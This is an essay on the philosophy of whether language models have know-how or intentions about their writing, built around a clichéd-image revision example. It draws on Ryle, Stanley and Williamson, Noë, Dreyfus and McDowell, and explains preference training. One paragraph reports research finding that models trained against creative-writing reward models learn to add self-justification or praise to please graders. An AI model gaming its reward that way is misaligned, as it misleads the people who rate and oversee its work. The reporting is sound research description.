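# Whether language models have know-how or intentions toward their own outputs

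## What the question is, and how a model comes to favour better writing

Large language models are programs that write by predicting text one small piece at a time. Many also comment on what they have written and revise it. Suppose a model writing a short story drafts "her heart was a caged bird", remarks that the image is worn, and replaces it with "her heart knocked like a pipe in a cold house". If a person did this, most readers would credit them with some skill and assume they intended the new sentence to do something the old one did not. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether models have such skill or intentions.

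On the simplest reading, the episode is only a trained routine. Training has made a remark about worn images likely after a stock phrase, and a less common phrase likely after the remark. On a more generous reading, the model has a skill. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle contrasted skill with drilled habit, because a skill is exercised with attention to success and failure and adjusted to new circumstances. A skilled model would keep the caged bird where the story needs it, for instance in a love letter by a character who writes badly. On the most demanding reading, the model also had an intention, meaning that some state of the model determined what the sentence should do and guided both the draft and the repair.

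The transcript is the same in all three cases. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) applies cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence to such cases. Good performance is evidence of competence, but further evidence can overturn that conclusion, because a system can succeed for the wrong reasons. Lists of clichés on the web very probably include caged birds, so a model could flag that phrase from memory and still miss a tired image that nobody has listed. A system can also fail at something it is competent to do, when an unrelated factor gets in the way. Millière and Buckner recommend controlled experiments with new material, and interventions on the internal processes that produce the behaviour.

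### Four separate questions

Arguments about the caged bird often run four questions together:

- Is the model sensitive to quality, so that what it does varies with how good a piece of text is?
- Does it have know-how, the knowledge a person has in knowing how to write a clear sentence?
- Does it intend its output?
- Does it experience anything?

Whether a model is sensitive to quality, whether it has know-how and whether it has intentions are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. A program that only scores paragraphs can be sensitive to quality without being able to write. A novelist still knows how to write while asleep, when she intends no sentence. A beginner may intend to write a fine sentence but not know how. These questions can also be answered without settling whether models have experiences. Millière and Buckner note that even if systems built on language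 models have some limited agency, it does not follow that they are conscious, and they report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models probably are not.

### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

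The model turns the text into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and at each layer a mechanism called attention updates the list with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. Attention lets a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the model writes.

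By the time the model remarks on the caged bird, its draft is part of its input. The remark is more predicted text, and the replacement depends on both the draft and the remark. The model could do all this without having planned the sentence, though it may have had a plan, since its activations at a given step could carry information about later words.

Two measures of these probabilities come up constantly in research on model writing. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that after "her heart was a" a model gives "caged" a probability of 0.5, "drum" 0.25, and "stone" and "locked" 0.125 each. With natural logarithms, the surprise of "caged" is 0.69 and that of "stone" is 2.08, in units called nats. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability:

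(0.5 × 0.69) + (0.25 × 1.39) + (0.125 × 2.08) + (0.125 × 2.08) ≈ 1.21 nats

If the model instead gave "caged" 0.97 and the other three words 0.01 each, the entropy would fall to about 0.17. Surprise is a property of the one token that appears, while entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before any token appears.

Worn images tend to have low surprise, but more surprising writing is not always better. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, cite earlier research which found that quality falls when text is either too probable or too improbable. Human prose is not the text a model finds most probable, but text sampled to be improbable is often defective. A bad image such as "Her heart was a fiscal quarter" would score very high on surprise. The measure also depends on what comes before the text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored stories without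 the writing prompt in front, a completion consisting of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token, because nothing earlier indicated what the text was about.

Some writers think this description of the machinery already settles the question in favour of the trained routine. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. It can predict that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the completed phrase states no fact for it to know. By the same argument, a model can predict that "worn" is likely to follow "caged bird" without knowing that the image is worn. Millière and Buckner reject a stronger inference, which they call the redescription fallacy. It holds that because pretraining rewards next-token prediction, models can do nothing else and so cannot have sophisticated capabilities.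 They reply that this ignores later training, which optimises models for other things, and confuses the goal that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Their reply seems right, but it shows only that models could have skill, and finding out whether they do requires studying trained models.

### How training rewards better writing

Nobody programs a definition of good prose into a model. Whatever sensitivity to quality it has comes from examples and comparisons, in stages.

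During pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of human text, including good and bad novels and very likely also reviews, workshop notes and editors' complaints about clichés. Detecting that a line is clichéd helps the model predict what a reviewer will write after quoting it, so some sensitivity to quality plausibly arises at this stage. But a pretrained model has no special tendency to use that sensitivity, because it continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

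Fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually prompts paired with good answers. The training counts errors only on the answers, so the model learns to respond rather than imitate the person asking.

The chosen examples can include the caged-bird routine itself. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used paragraphs drafted by AI models and edited by expert writers to fine-tune GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both well behind the leading models of late 2026. They trained the models to list a draft's weak spans, such as clichés, write a replacement for each, and then substitute the replacements into the draft. The tuned models produced 20 edited versions of each new draft. A separate scoring model, trained on the experts' edits, discarded any version that scored below the draft and picked the best. Nine professional writers ranked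 the results, with 1 as the top rank. The best-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for an edit chosen at random from those not discarded and 2.26 for the original draft.

A trained routine of spotting and replacing weak phrases can improve prose. About three quarters of the improvement in average rank came from using the edit the scoring model chose instead of a random one. In this system, much of the judgment about which edits were better came from the scoring model rather than the model that did the rewriting.

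Preference training works on comparisons of that kind. Lambert explains that fine-tuning shows a model one answer to copy, token by token, whereas preference training compares whole responses and also pushes the model away from the worse ones. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. A reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, then learns to give the chosen responses higher scores. *RLMR* (2025) describes a reward model for creative writing trained on 200,000 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them.

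The usual mathematics comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every item has a positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its score r, dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by A's strength gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

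Suppose the reward model scores the revised passage, with the knocking pipe, at 1.2 and the one with the caged bird at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a grader will prefer the revision is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so scores of 6.2 and 5.2 would give the same prediction. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the grader's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the grader picked the revision and 1.31 if the grader picked the caged bird. The second result would push the two scores towards each other.

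The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. With either method, if passages with stock images keep losing comparisons, the model comes to produce fewer of them. It would take separate experiments to find out whether the model also becomes a better judge of other people's prose.

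### What the graders' choices leave out

The formula contains two scores and a choice, but not the grader's reason for the choice. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. One grader might pick the second for its line about the fish's three-second memory, and another because its rhymes are less insistent, but the dataset would record the same thing for both. The strength of a preference also tends to be lost. Some early projects had graders answer on an eight-point scale and then reduced the answers to a binary signal. A chosen response only has to be better than the one it was compared with, so both may be poor.

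Researchers can try to recover judges' reasons afterwards. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, observe that a reward model can predict which of two responses a judge will prefer without showing why. They searched seven preference datasets for features that distinguish the paired responses, then tested which features were associated with being chosen. On LMArena, a public site where users compare models, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's predicted win rate by 19 points, with length held constant. Reddit users favoured informal language and jokes, which graders in two of the other datasets marked down. In one dataset, some graders had written explanations, and 60.4% of these matched at least one feature that the method had found in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those absent. People's reasons can therefore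 be partly reflected in features of the text. But the standard formula doesn't use written explanations, and Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the choices.

What people say they value in a response does not fully explain how they rate one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Features that the survey never mentioned, such as length and formatting, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures designed to capture the seven qualities. Still, people who valued a quality did favour models that other participants perceived as strong in it. Graders may well respond to something like real quality that the crude text measures miss. A model trained on their ratings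 could learn to produce that quality, or it could learn the length and bullet points that accompany it.

The choice of graders also matters. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human passages with passages that AI models wrote from prompts alone. The trained readers preferred the quality of the human writing, by odds of roughly eight to one. The general readers leaned towards the AI writing, though they hardly agreed with one another. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) likewise found that different groups of readers consistently weigh different features of a text, and concluded that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Models trained on general readers' choices could therefore come to treat different images as worn than models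 trained on novelists' choices.

The model may have learned in training to make remarks like the one about the caged bird. According to *Writing-Zero* (2025), reward models for creative writing can favour responses that add self-justification or praise to the text, and models trained against them learn to add it. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B trained against an ordinary single-score reward model added explanations that averaged 417 in length, compared with 125 for a version with fine-tuning alone and 58 for one trained with a reward method designed to resist the problem. "That image is worn" is a related kind of comment, and a model could come to produce it because graders liked the sentences that followed, or because they liked seeing a writer take care.

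## What separates know-how from a trained habit

A model that flags clichéd imagery learned to do so from examples and comparisons. Human writers also learn from examples and criticism, so a behaviour isn't a mere habit just because training produced it. Ryle (1945) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that practice produces both habits and skills, and that they differ in what a person is afterwards ready to do. He developed the argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), and much of the later work on know-how defends it or tries to answer it.

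### Drill and training

Ryle distinguishes drill from training. Drill is repetition until a response becomes automatic, which is how recruits learn rifle drill and circus seals learn their tricks. Training includes some drill, but the teacher also criticises and gives examples, and pupils come to judge their own performances. A recruit who learns to read a map learns what a mistake is and how to correct it. Ryle also thought a teacher could train literary style but not convey it as information.

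A trained habit repeats the same performance each time, whereas a skilled performer adjusts to what has just happened. Ryle describes a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, who tests his footing, tends not to repeat a mistake and keeps using a trick that works. A good clock keeps time and a trained seal performs flawlessly, but neither is skilled, because neither applies a standard to what it does. Skilled people are ready to detect and correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from others. This readiness is a disposition rather than a separate event that accompanies the performance. A careful driver would cope with a runaway donkey even though he has never imagined meeting one.

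Know-how is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. Glass shows its brittleness in one way, by breaking when struck, but know-how shows itself in indefinitely many ways. *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (Bäckström and Gustafsson, 2017) illustrates this with Ryle's example of a clove hitch. A person who knows how to tie one can also correct a bad one, teach a beginner, and work out from a failed knot which step went wrong.

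No single performance can show whether someone has a skill. Ryle imagines a drunkard at the chessboard who makes the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. The spectators will put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he would not make the move again in the same position or applaud it from another player, and he cannot explain it. A marksman's bull's-eye was skill if he can still get near the centre when the wind rises and the target moves. Ryle thought that a modest number of varied performances usually settles the question beyond reasonable doubt.

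Ryle allowed that a boy could learn chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching others and noticing which of his own moves they accepted. Preference training is a little like that, so the lack of stated rules doesn't count against a model. But Ryle also wrote that a skilled agent "is still learning", and a model's weights stay fixed while it writes, though it can still adjust within a conversation. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, note that a few examples in a prompt can lead a model to perform a new task. The adjustment disappears when the conversation ends, but that seems to limit what the model retains more than how skilfully it works, since a person who could form no new long-term memories might still write and revise well.

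### The regress argument

Ryle's opponent is the intellectualist, who holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. The intellectualists he attacked believed that a person acts intelligently by first considering a relevant truth and then acting on it. People who make good jokes usually can't state any rules for making them, and people reasoned validly before Aristotle wrote down rules of logic. An intellectualist can answer that they consider the rules quickly and without noticing. The regress argument is meant to rule out that answer as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs it from premises like these:

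1. Anyone who does something uses know-how to do it.
2. Know-how consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, a person must consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is itself something a person does.

Suppose a novelist cuts the line "her heart was a caged bird". This takes know-how, and if know-how is knowledge of a fact, the fact might be that worn images weaken a story. She must consider this fact in order to use it. But considering it is also something she does, so it takes know-how too, which would be knowledge of a further fact that she must also consider. She would have to consider infinitely many facts before she could cut the line. Ryle compared this to a world where nobody can borrow money because nobody has any.

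Ryle also argued that considering a maxim takes intelligence. The novelist has to think of the one relevant maxim out of thousands. She then has to see how it applies to a particular sentence, and no maxim is detailed enough to specify that.

Intellectualists have attacked the first and third premises. In a 2001 paper that revived the debate, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson accept the first only for intentional actions. A clown who trips on purpose uses know-how, but a clumsy man who trips by accident does not. The regress then stops if people can consider facts without intending to, as a driver may when braking at a red light. Carl Ginet had already rejected the third premise in 1975. Someone who turns the knob and pushes to leave a room uses the knowledge that this opens the door, without putting that fact into words, even silently.

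Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replies that people might consider facts unconsciously, and that this would still be something they do, unlike digesting food. He is right that a person's own impressions can't settle whether they are considering a fact. But the regress argument works only if using a fact always involves considering it, and the possibility that people consider facts unconsciously is not a reason to believe they always do. An intellectualist who thinks known facts guide action directly can reject the third premise and keep the rest.

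A newer version of the regress argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Brian Weatherson (2017), doesn't rely on the act of considering. Its premise is that any intelligent performance draws on know-how, whether or not the person intended it. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot has done something intelligent without intending to remember. Using the right fact at the right moment can be intelligent in the same way, so it too needs know-how, and the regress returns. Intellectualists can answer that using the right fact is evidence of know-how without being guided by it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. They can also reply that if using a fact takes further know-how, using know-how may too, in which case Ryle's own view faces the same regress.

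Ryle's regress argument refutes the view that every intelligent act gets its intelligence from an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, which is a narrower view than the one he wanted to refute. Know-how could still be knowledge of facts, as long as something other than more knowledge of facts causes the right fact to be applied.

Even the narrower result matters for language models, because they often state a rule before they act on it. When a model writes "that image is worn" and then replaces the image, it does openly what Ryle's opponents thought everyone does silently. If the repair is skilful, its skill can't all come from the remark, since a model could also make the remark by rote or at the wrong moment. A model could recite a whole style guide and still write badly, like the poor chess player Ryle describes, who learns every maxim his opponent knows and can recite them on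 demand. He still plays badly because he doesn't think of the right maxim when he needs it, or can't see how to apply it.

### The intellectualist reply

Stanley and Williamson also gave a positive argument, based on grammar. Habgood-Coote's *Knowledge-How, Abilities, and Questions* explains it with the phrase "how one can open the door". Linguists usually treat such a phrase as expressing a question, and a question as the set of its possible answers, such as that one can open the door by jiggling the key in the lock. These answers are propositions, which can be true or false. So knowing how to open the door seems to be knowing that some such answer is true. In general, a person knows how to do something if, for some way w, they know that w is a way to do it.

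The formula looks too easy to satisfy. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes the instructor, who is right, and so knows that this is a way to swim, but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that the person must grasp the way under a "practical mode of presentation", which means grasping it as something to carry out and not, like the beginner, only as something to point at.

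Critics complain that this addition is obscure, or that it reintroduces know-how under another name. Stanley later tried to do without it by arguing that the beginner learns only how she could swim after training, but needs to know how she can swim in her present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample based on work by Ephraim Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, forgets how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown if thrown into a pool.

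So the intellectualist probably needs a practical way of grasping things. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify this idea by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations a system can perform. On her account, people represent a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can execute, so anyone who does this is able to do the task. That brings intellectualism much closer to Ryle's view, since both now tie know-how to ability, but they still disagree about whether the performer must also know a truth. This is a serious extra requirement for a language model, because knowing a truth is usually thought to involve a well-founded belief, and it is disputable whether models have beliefs.

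### Ability without know-how, and know-how without ability

Stanley and Williamson denied that knowing how to do something is simply being able to do it. A pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, but she still knows how. Noë replies that she still has the ability but lacks something she needs to use it, so her situation is more like losing her piano than never having learned to play. Similarly, if a length limit cuts off an answer before the model reaches a weak paragraph, or an operator has told it to leave drafts alone, its failure to revise isn't evidence that it lacks the ability.

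Their other example is a ski-jumping instructor who can't do the jumps she teaches. Noë thinks whether she knows how to do them depends on her history. If she jumped well for years and is now too old or injured, she is like the pianist. If she never could jump, she knows facts about how jumping is done but doesn't know how to do it. By the same reasoning, a model that explains what is wrong with stock images might know how good writers avoid them without knowing how to avoid them itself.

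Success can also come without know-how. Someone who has never bowled may throw a strike on the first attempt. Noë says this person knows how to throw a ball down the lane but has not acquired the skill of bowling strikes. A single good replacement for the caged bird could likewise be luck.

Noë adds his own regress argument. To grasp a proposition, a person must understand the concepts in it. If understanding a concept always consisted in grasping more propositions, nobody could ever grasp one. Understanding some concepts must therefore rest on abilities. Understanding "red", for example, is probably a disposition to apply the word to the right things. This argument seems stronger than Ryle's because it doesn't depend on any act of considering a proposition. But Noë admits that intellectualists could accept it if they could show that these basic abilities are not know-how.

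Habgood-Coote proposes a compromise. He points out that the grammatical argument concerns only what know-how relates a person to, which is propositions that answer a question. It doesn't show that the relation is ordinary factual knowledge, and the practical character of know-how suggests that it is an ability. On his view, to know how to do something is to be able to work out how to do it "on the fly". The person has to be able to produce the answers while acting, and the answers have to be detailed enough to fit the situation. Someone who has only read a book about skiing can answer general questions about it, but not the question of how to handle a particular patch of ice. A skilled skier answers that question by turning, and may be unable to describe what she did. This account fits revision well, because an editor can't learn how to fix every weak sentence from a single fact.

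### Applications to neural networks

Gillies (2024), in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, argues that deep neural networks, which include language models, produce know-how. His examples include recognising speech, translating and playing Go. People who do these things clearly have know-how, though they often can't explain how they do them. Gillies reasons that if unexplained skill is acceptable in people, it should be acceptable in networks.

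Gillies contrasts know-how with what he calls knowledge with a rationale, which rests on an explicit justification. The ancient Greeks and Romans had always seen day and night alternate within 24 hours, but the pattern fails near the poles. Newton's theory and the earth's rotation explain both why it usually holds and where it fails. Judges also have to give reasons for their verdicts. He argues that networks generally can't supply such a rationale because nobody can follow how they reach their results. The network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 already had 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million weights. He acknowledges that methods for explaining networks have had some success, and that what people know about the training data can help support a network's results, although a language model's data may be too large and varied for that to help much.

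Language models complicate the second half of Gillies's conclusion, since they can write out reasons, and a reader can judge whether a written reason is good without knowing how the network produced it. The first half depends on a lenient test. Gillies holds that we usually find out whether people know how to do something by asking them to do it. This separates the competent from the incompetent, but Ryle's seal would pass. Gillies mentions a better test, whether the performance survives small changes, when he discusses strange errors. Changing a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant, too few for a person to notice, led one network to classify it as a car. A performance that fails after so slight a change looks more like the product of drill than of know-how.

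Yildirim and Paul use a similar test. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which a system has by being able to perform a wide range of tasks. They suggest that it comes from working out what task a text sets. To predict what follows "TL;DR", for instance, a model has to treat the preceding passage as something to summarise. The published version of the paper, *From task structures to world models* (2024), defines instrumental knowledge as knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument. Yildirim and Paul contrast it with worldly knowledge, which requires a system to use a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how things in the world behave.

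Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box in all ten trials. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it gave the wrong answer in eight trials out of ten. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works well for common wordings and badly for rare ones. Two questions put to one old model can't show much about models in general, but it is easy to test other subjects the same way, by rewording a question and comparing the answers.

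Yildirim and Paul also report contrary evidence from a small language model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the model's activations, and changing this internal board changed the model's next moves accordingly. So next-token training can produce a world model, at least in a small domain with more than a million training examples. Yildirim and Paul doubt that the result extends easily to everything people write about.

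Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks more closely at what a general capacity would be, as opposed to a store of memorised answers. Budding draws on the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described a kind of tacit knowledge. It is more than behaviour that happens to fit a rule and less than a rule written down inside the system. Budding illustrates Davies's three conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin":

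- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs represent something, as sentences about landmarks do.
- Causal systematicity: one internal mechanism handles all the inputs that share a pattern, such as every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs share a property inside the network that sends them to the same mechanism.

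Davies denied that neural networks that represent a word as a pattern spread over many units meet the last condition. The pattern shifts with context, so "coffee" has no single pattern common to "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding requires similarity instead of a shared property. Language models give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and Budding argues that this is enough to make the models process those words similarly.

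Budding discusses evidence from experiments on GPT-J, an early language model, by Meng and colleagues in 2022. They altered the part of the network that seemed to store a fact, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change largely carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, editing one should not have changed the others. Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over, and Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored.

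The argument here depends mostly on the editing experiments, because a network could in principle treat two similar inputs quite differently. Those experiments concern facts about landmarks, though, and writing well is a different sort of achievement. Ryle had already rejected the idea that skilled people know the relevant rules "implicitly", because someone could know them all and still perform foolishly. Davies's tacit knowledge is harder to reject, since by definition it helps cause the performance. But it too can exist without good judgment, and Budding leaves open whether it counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

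### Whether Ryle was describing inner states

Some of Ryle's readers would object to much of this debate. Julia Tanney argues, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that philosophers misread him when they treat know-how and knowledge of facts as two kinds of inner state. If an inner state is supposed to explain why an action is intelligent, something still has to explain why the person applied its content properly, and calling the application automatic doesn't explain that. Tanney gives the example of a puppy that has learned to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should, but the two sentences mean the same thing in this context, and nobody would conclude from them that he has two kinds of knowledge.

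Bäckström and Gustafsson also deny that Ryle treats skill as ordinary behaviour with something added. Saying that a bird is migrating explains its flight south by what birds of that kind do, rather than reporting a second event. Calling a repair skilful likewise connects it with what the writer has learned and would do elsewhere. This does not make Ryle a behaviourist who reduces skill to patterns of response. He counted a tennis player's unhesitating strokes as thinking, whereas the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that skill replaces thought as it becomes fluent.

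If this reading is right, finding a mechanism inside a model that detects worn images would not amount to finding the model's know-how. Ryle complained that if intelligence lay in hidden causes, nobody could tell another person from a robot by watching them. But on his view, studying a model's inner workings can still be useful. Know-how depends on what an agent would do in an open-ended range of situations, and researchers can test only some of them. Understanding the mechanism can help them predict what the model would do in the rest.

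### What would count as skill with the caged bird

On Ryle's account, researchers should test the model in varied situations. They could give it tired images that appear on no list of clichés, or a story in which the heroine really keeps caged birds. They could ask it to revise the love letter by the character who writes badly, to find the weak image in someone else's draft, and to work out why a paragraph is ineffective. They should also look at its replacements across many stories. If it keeps comparing heartbeats to pipes knocking in cold houses, it has exchanged one habit for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ryle's remark that a person can know in part how to do something, so a model that passes only some of these tests may have part of the skill.

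An intellectualist would want evidence that the model knows some truth about revision and that this knowledge guides its edits. If the model says that an image drawn from the scene is fresher than a stock one, but then replaces the caged bird with another stock image, it is like the beginner at the pool. Given good evidence that the story's readers are small children who have never heard the caged-bird comparison, the model should change both its opinion and its edits. A model that edits well but can't state the principle could still have know-how, because a practical grasp of how to do something doesn't have to be in words.

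To respect Noë's distinctions, a researcher would need to test criticism and writing separately, remove obstacles such as length limits, and look for more than one success. To test Habgood-Coote's version, a researcher could give the model several weak sentences that each need a different remedy. One might need its image cut, another might need a more exact image, and a third might need its image left alone. The model would have to find the right remedy for each sentence as it worked, whether or not it could explain its choice.

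For Gillies, reliably improving drafts would normally be enough for know-how. A rationale would require more, such as a reason that connects the judgment that an image is "worn" with independent evidence about how often readers have met it and how they respond to it.

Yildirim and Paul's sphere and cube example suggests a test that changes the words but keeps the image. A model might criticize "her heart was a caged bird" but not "the organ in her chest was a finch behind wire". The second version has problems of its own, but it makes the same comparison, and a critic who understood the first criticism should notice that. Worldly knowledge would also require some model of readers, since an image becomes worn when they encounter it repeatedly.

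Budding's approach calls for researchers to look for activity inside the model that accompanies clichéd images in text, suppress it, and check whether the model no longer flags any of them but still catches spelling mistakes. If they have to suppress the response to each phrase separately, the model has probably memorised a list.

The same model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose a single mechanism leads a model to remove every worn image, however the writer words it. The model could then satisfy Davies's conditions as Budding adapts them. But it would also take the caged bird out of the love letter, where the character is meant to write badly, and Ryle would have good reason to call that a habit.

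## Whether fluent skill needs thought, a body or something at stake

Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, disagreed with Ryle about fluent skill. He believed that an expert tennis player has stopped thinking about the game and no longer uses rules to play it. His account fits language models in one respect, since they write without consulting a rulebook. But Dreyfus thought this kind of fluency belongs to creatures that have bodies and care whether they succeed. A language model has no body and, arguably, nothing to lose by writing badly.

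### From following rules to responding

Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, divides an adult's progress in a skill into five stages. For a driver they go like this:

1. The novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour.
2. The advanced beginner also uses features that only experience teaches, such as the sound of a straining engine.
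3. The competent driver has too many features to attend to, so he chooses a plan that tells him which to ignore. No rule chose the plan for him, so he feels responsible for how it turns out.
4. The proficient driver sees at once that he is taking a wet curve too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
5. The expert sees what to do as well, and does it without calculating.

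Dreyfus held that a driver's relief at getting round a curve and shock at a skid strengthen good responses and inhibit bad ones, until these responses replace the rules. He thought a learner who stays emotionally detached stops improving. As evidence that experts don't deliberate, he pointed out that excellent chess players can make a move every five to ten seconds, which leaves almost no time to compare alternatives, without playing much worse.

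If experts consult neither a rule nor a picture of their goal, something else has to guide them. Dreyfus took his answer from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. People looking at a painting drift to the distance from which they see it best. An expert tennis player likewise feels a tension when her arm and racket are out of position, and moves in whatever way relieves it. She senses that she is getting closer to the best position but couldn't say what that position is.

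This resembles the children's game of "hot and cold", which works only because the player giving the clues knows where the object is. Dreyfus thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had explained how a brain could manage without that knowledge. On Freeman's theory, an animal's successes and failures reshape its neural connections. When it is next in a similar situation, its brain activity tends towards a particular state, as a ball on hilly ground rolls towards the nearest low point, and the animal's movements follow. An editor who keeps adjusting a sentence until it stops bothering her, without ever working out what was wrong with it, may be doing something similar.

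### Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus also wanted to explain how experience could guide action without stored rules or memories, and he found a mechanism in simulated neural networks. A trainer pairs inputs with the right outputs by adjusting the network's connections. Similar inputs then produce similar outputs, although the network can't retrieve any particular lesson. The network's internal state when an input arrives also affects the output, and Dreyfus compared this state to the expectations an expert brings to a situation. A language model is a much larger network of the same general kind, and it doesn't look up a rule about clichés when the caged bird comes up.

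Dreyfus thought these networks lacked a human way of generalising. Any two things are alike in countless ways. Suppose an editor marks twenty images as clichéd, and all of them happen to mention animals. A network trained on her marks might learn to avoid animals rather than clichés. Its trainer would call this a failure to generalise, but Dreyfus noted that one could equally say the network had learned a different category.

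He argued that people mostly avoid such mismatches because they have similar brains, their bodies make them meet the same things early and often, and similar outcomes satisfy them. He thought a network with no front or back and "no emotional response to its failures and successes" would almost certainly miss the similarities people see.

For text, that prediction looks too pessimistic, probably because a language model gets some of these constraints second-hand. People with bodies wrote its training text, and they wrote most about what people with bodies notice. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that much of meaning is embedded in common patterns of language use, so a model can produce human-like text without having a mind or simulating one. Preference training adds a record of what satisfied human graders. The match may still be imperfect. GPT-4's trouble with the sphere and the cube, which Yildirim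 and Paul reported, is the kind of error Dreyfus would have expected. His objection is most useful as a prediction, which researchers can test by checking whether a model groups together the images that readers find worn.

The felt pull towards a better position is harder to find in a model. Training reduces error step by step, but it ends before the model writes, and next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that a second draft will improve on the first. A simple test is to ask a model to revise a sentence that already works. If it changes the sentence, it is responding to the request rather than to a fault. A model with something like Dreyfus's sense of deviation would make large changes to a bad sentence and smaller ones to a fair sentence, and would stop once the sentence worked.

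### The argument with McDowell

The philosopher John McDowell accepted that experts act without deliberating but denied that they act without concepts. He held that skilled action in adult humans is "permeated with mindedness". In his view, an expert's experience is always available for judgment and reasoning, even when she isn't reasoning, and the answer to "Who is acting?" is always "I am."

Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, replied that having a capacity doesn't mean it is always in use. A carpenter uses a concept when he notices that a hammer is too heavy for the job, but when the work goes well he doesn't notice the hammer. Dreyfus quoted Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that "there is no I" when he runs after a streetcar, and recalled a grandmaster who, under time pressure, sometimes found his arm making a move before he had taken in the board. Dreyfus thought such experts only need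 to be able to start monitoring themselves when the brain signals that something is going wrong, and that monitoring themselves all the time would reduce them from expertise to competence.

The two also disagreed about Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who developed trouble throwing to first base. Dreyfus blamed Knoblauch's thinking about his throws. McDowell answered that even at his best Knoblauch knew he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a review of a book of essays on the debate, objects that such "banal facts" don't explain the fine adjustments that make a throw good. Experts can also be wrong about those adjustments. Many cricket batsmen believe they keep their eye on the ball, but experiments show that they don't.

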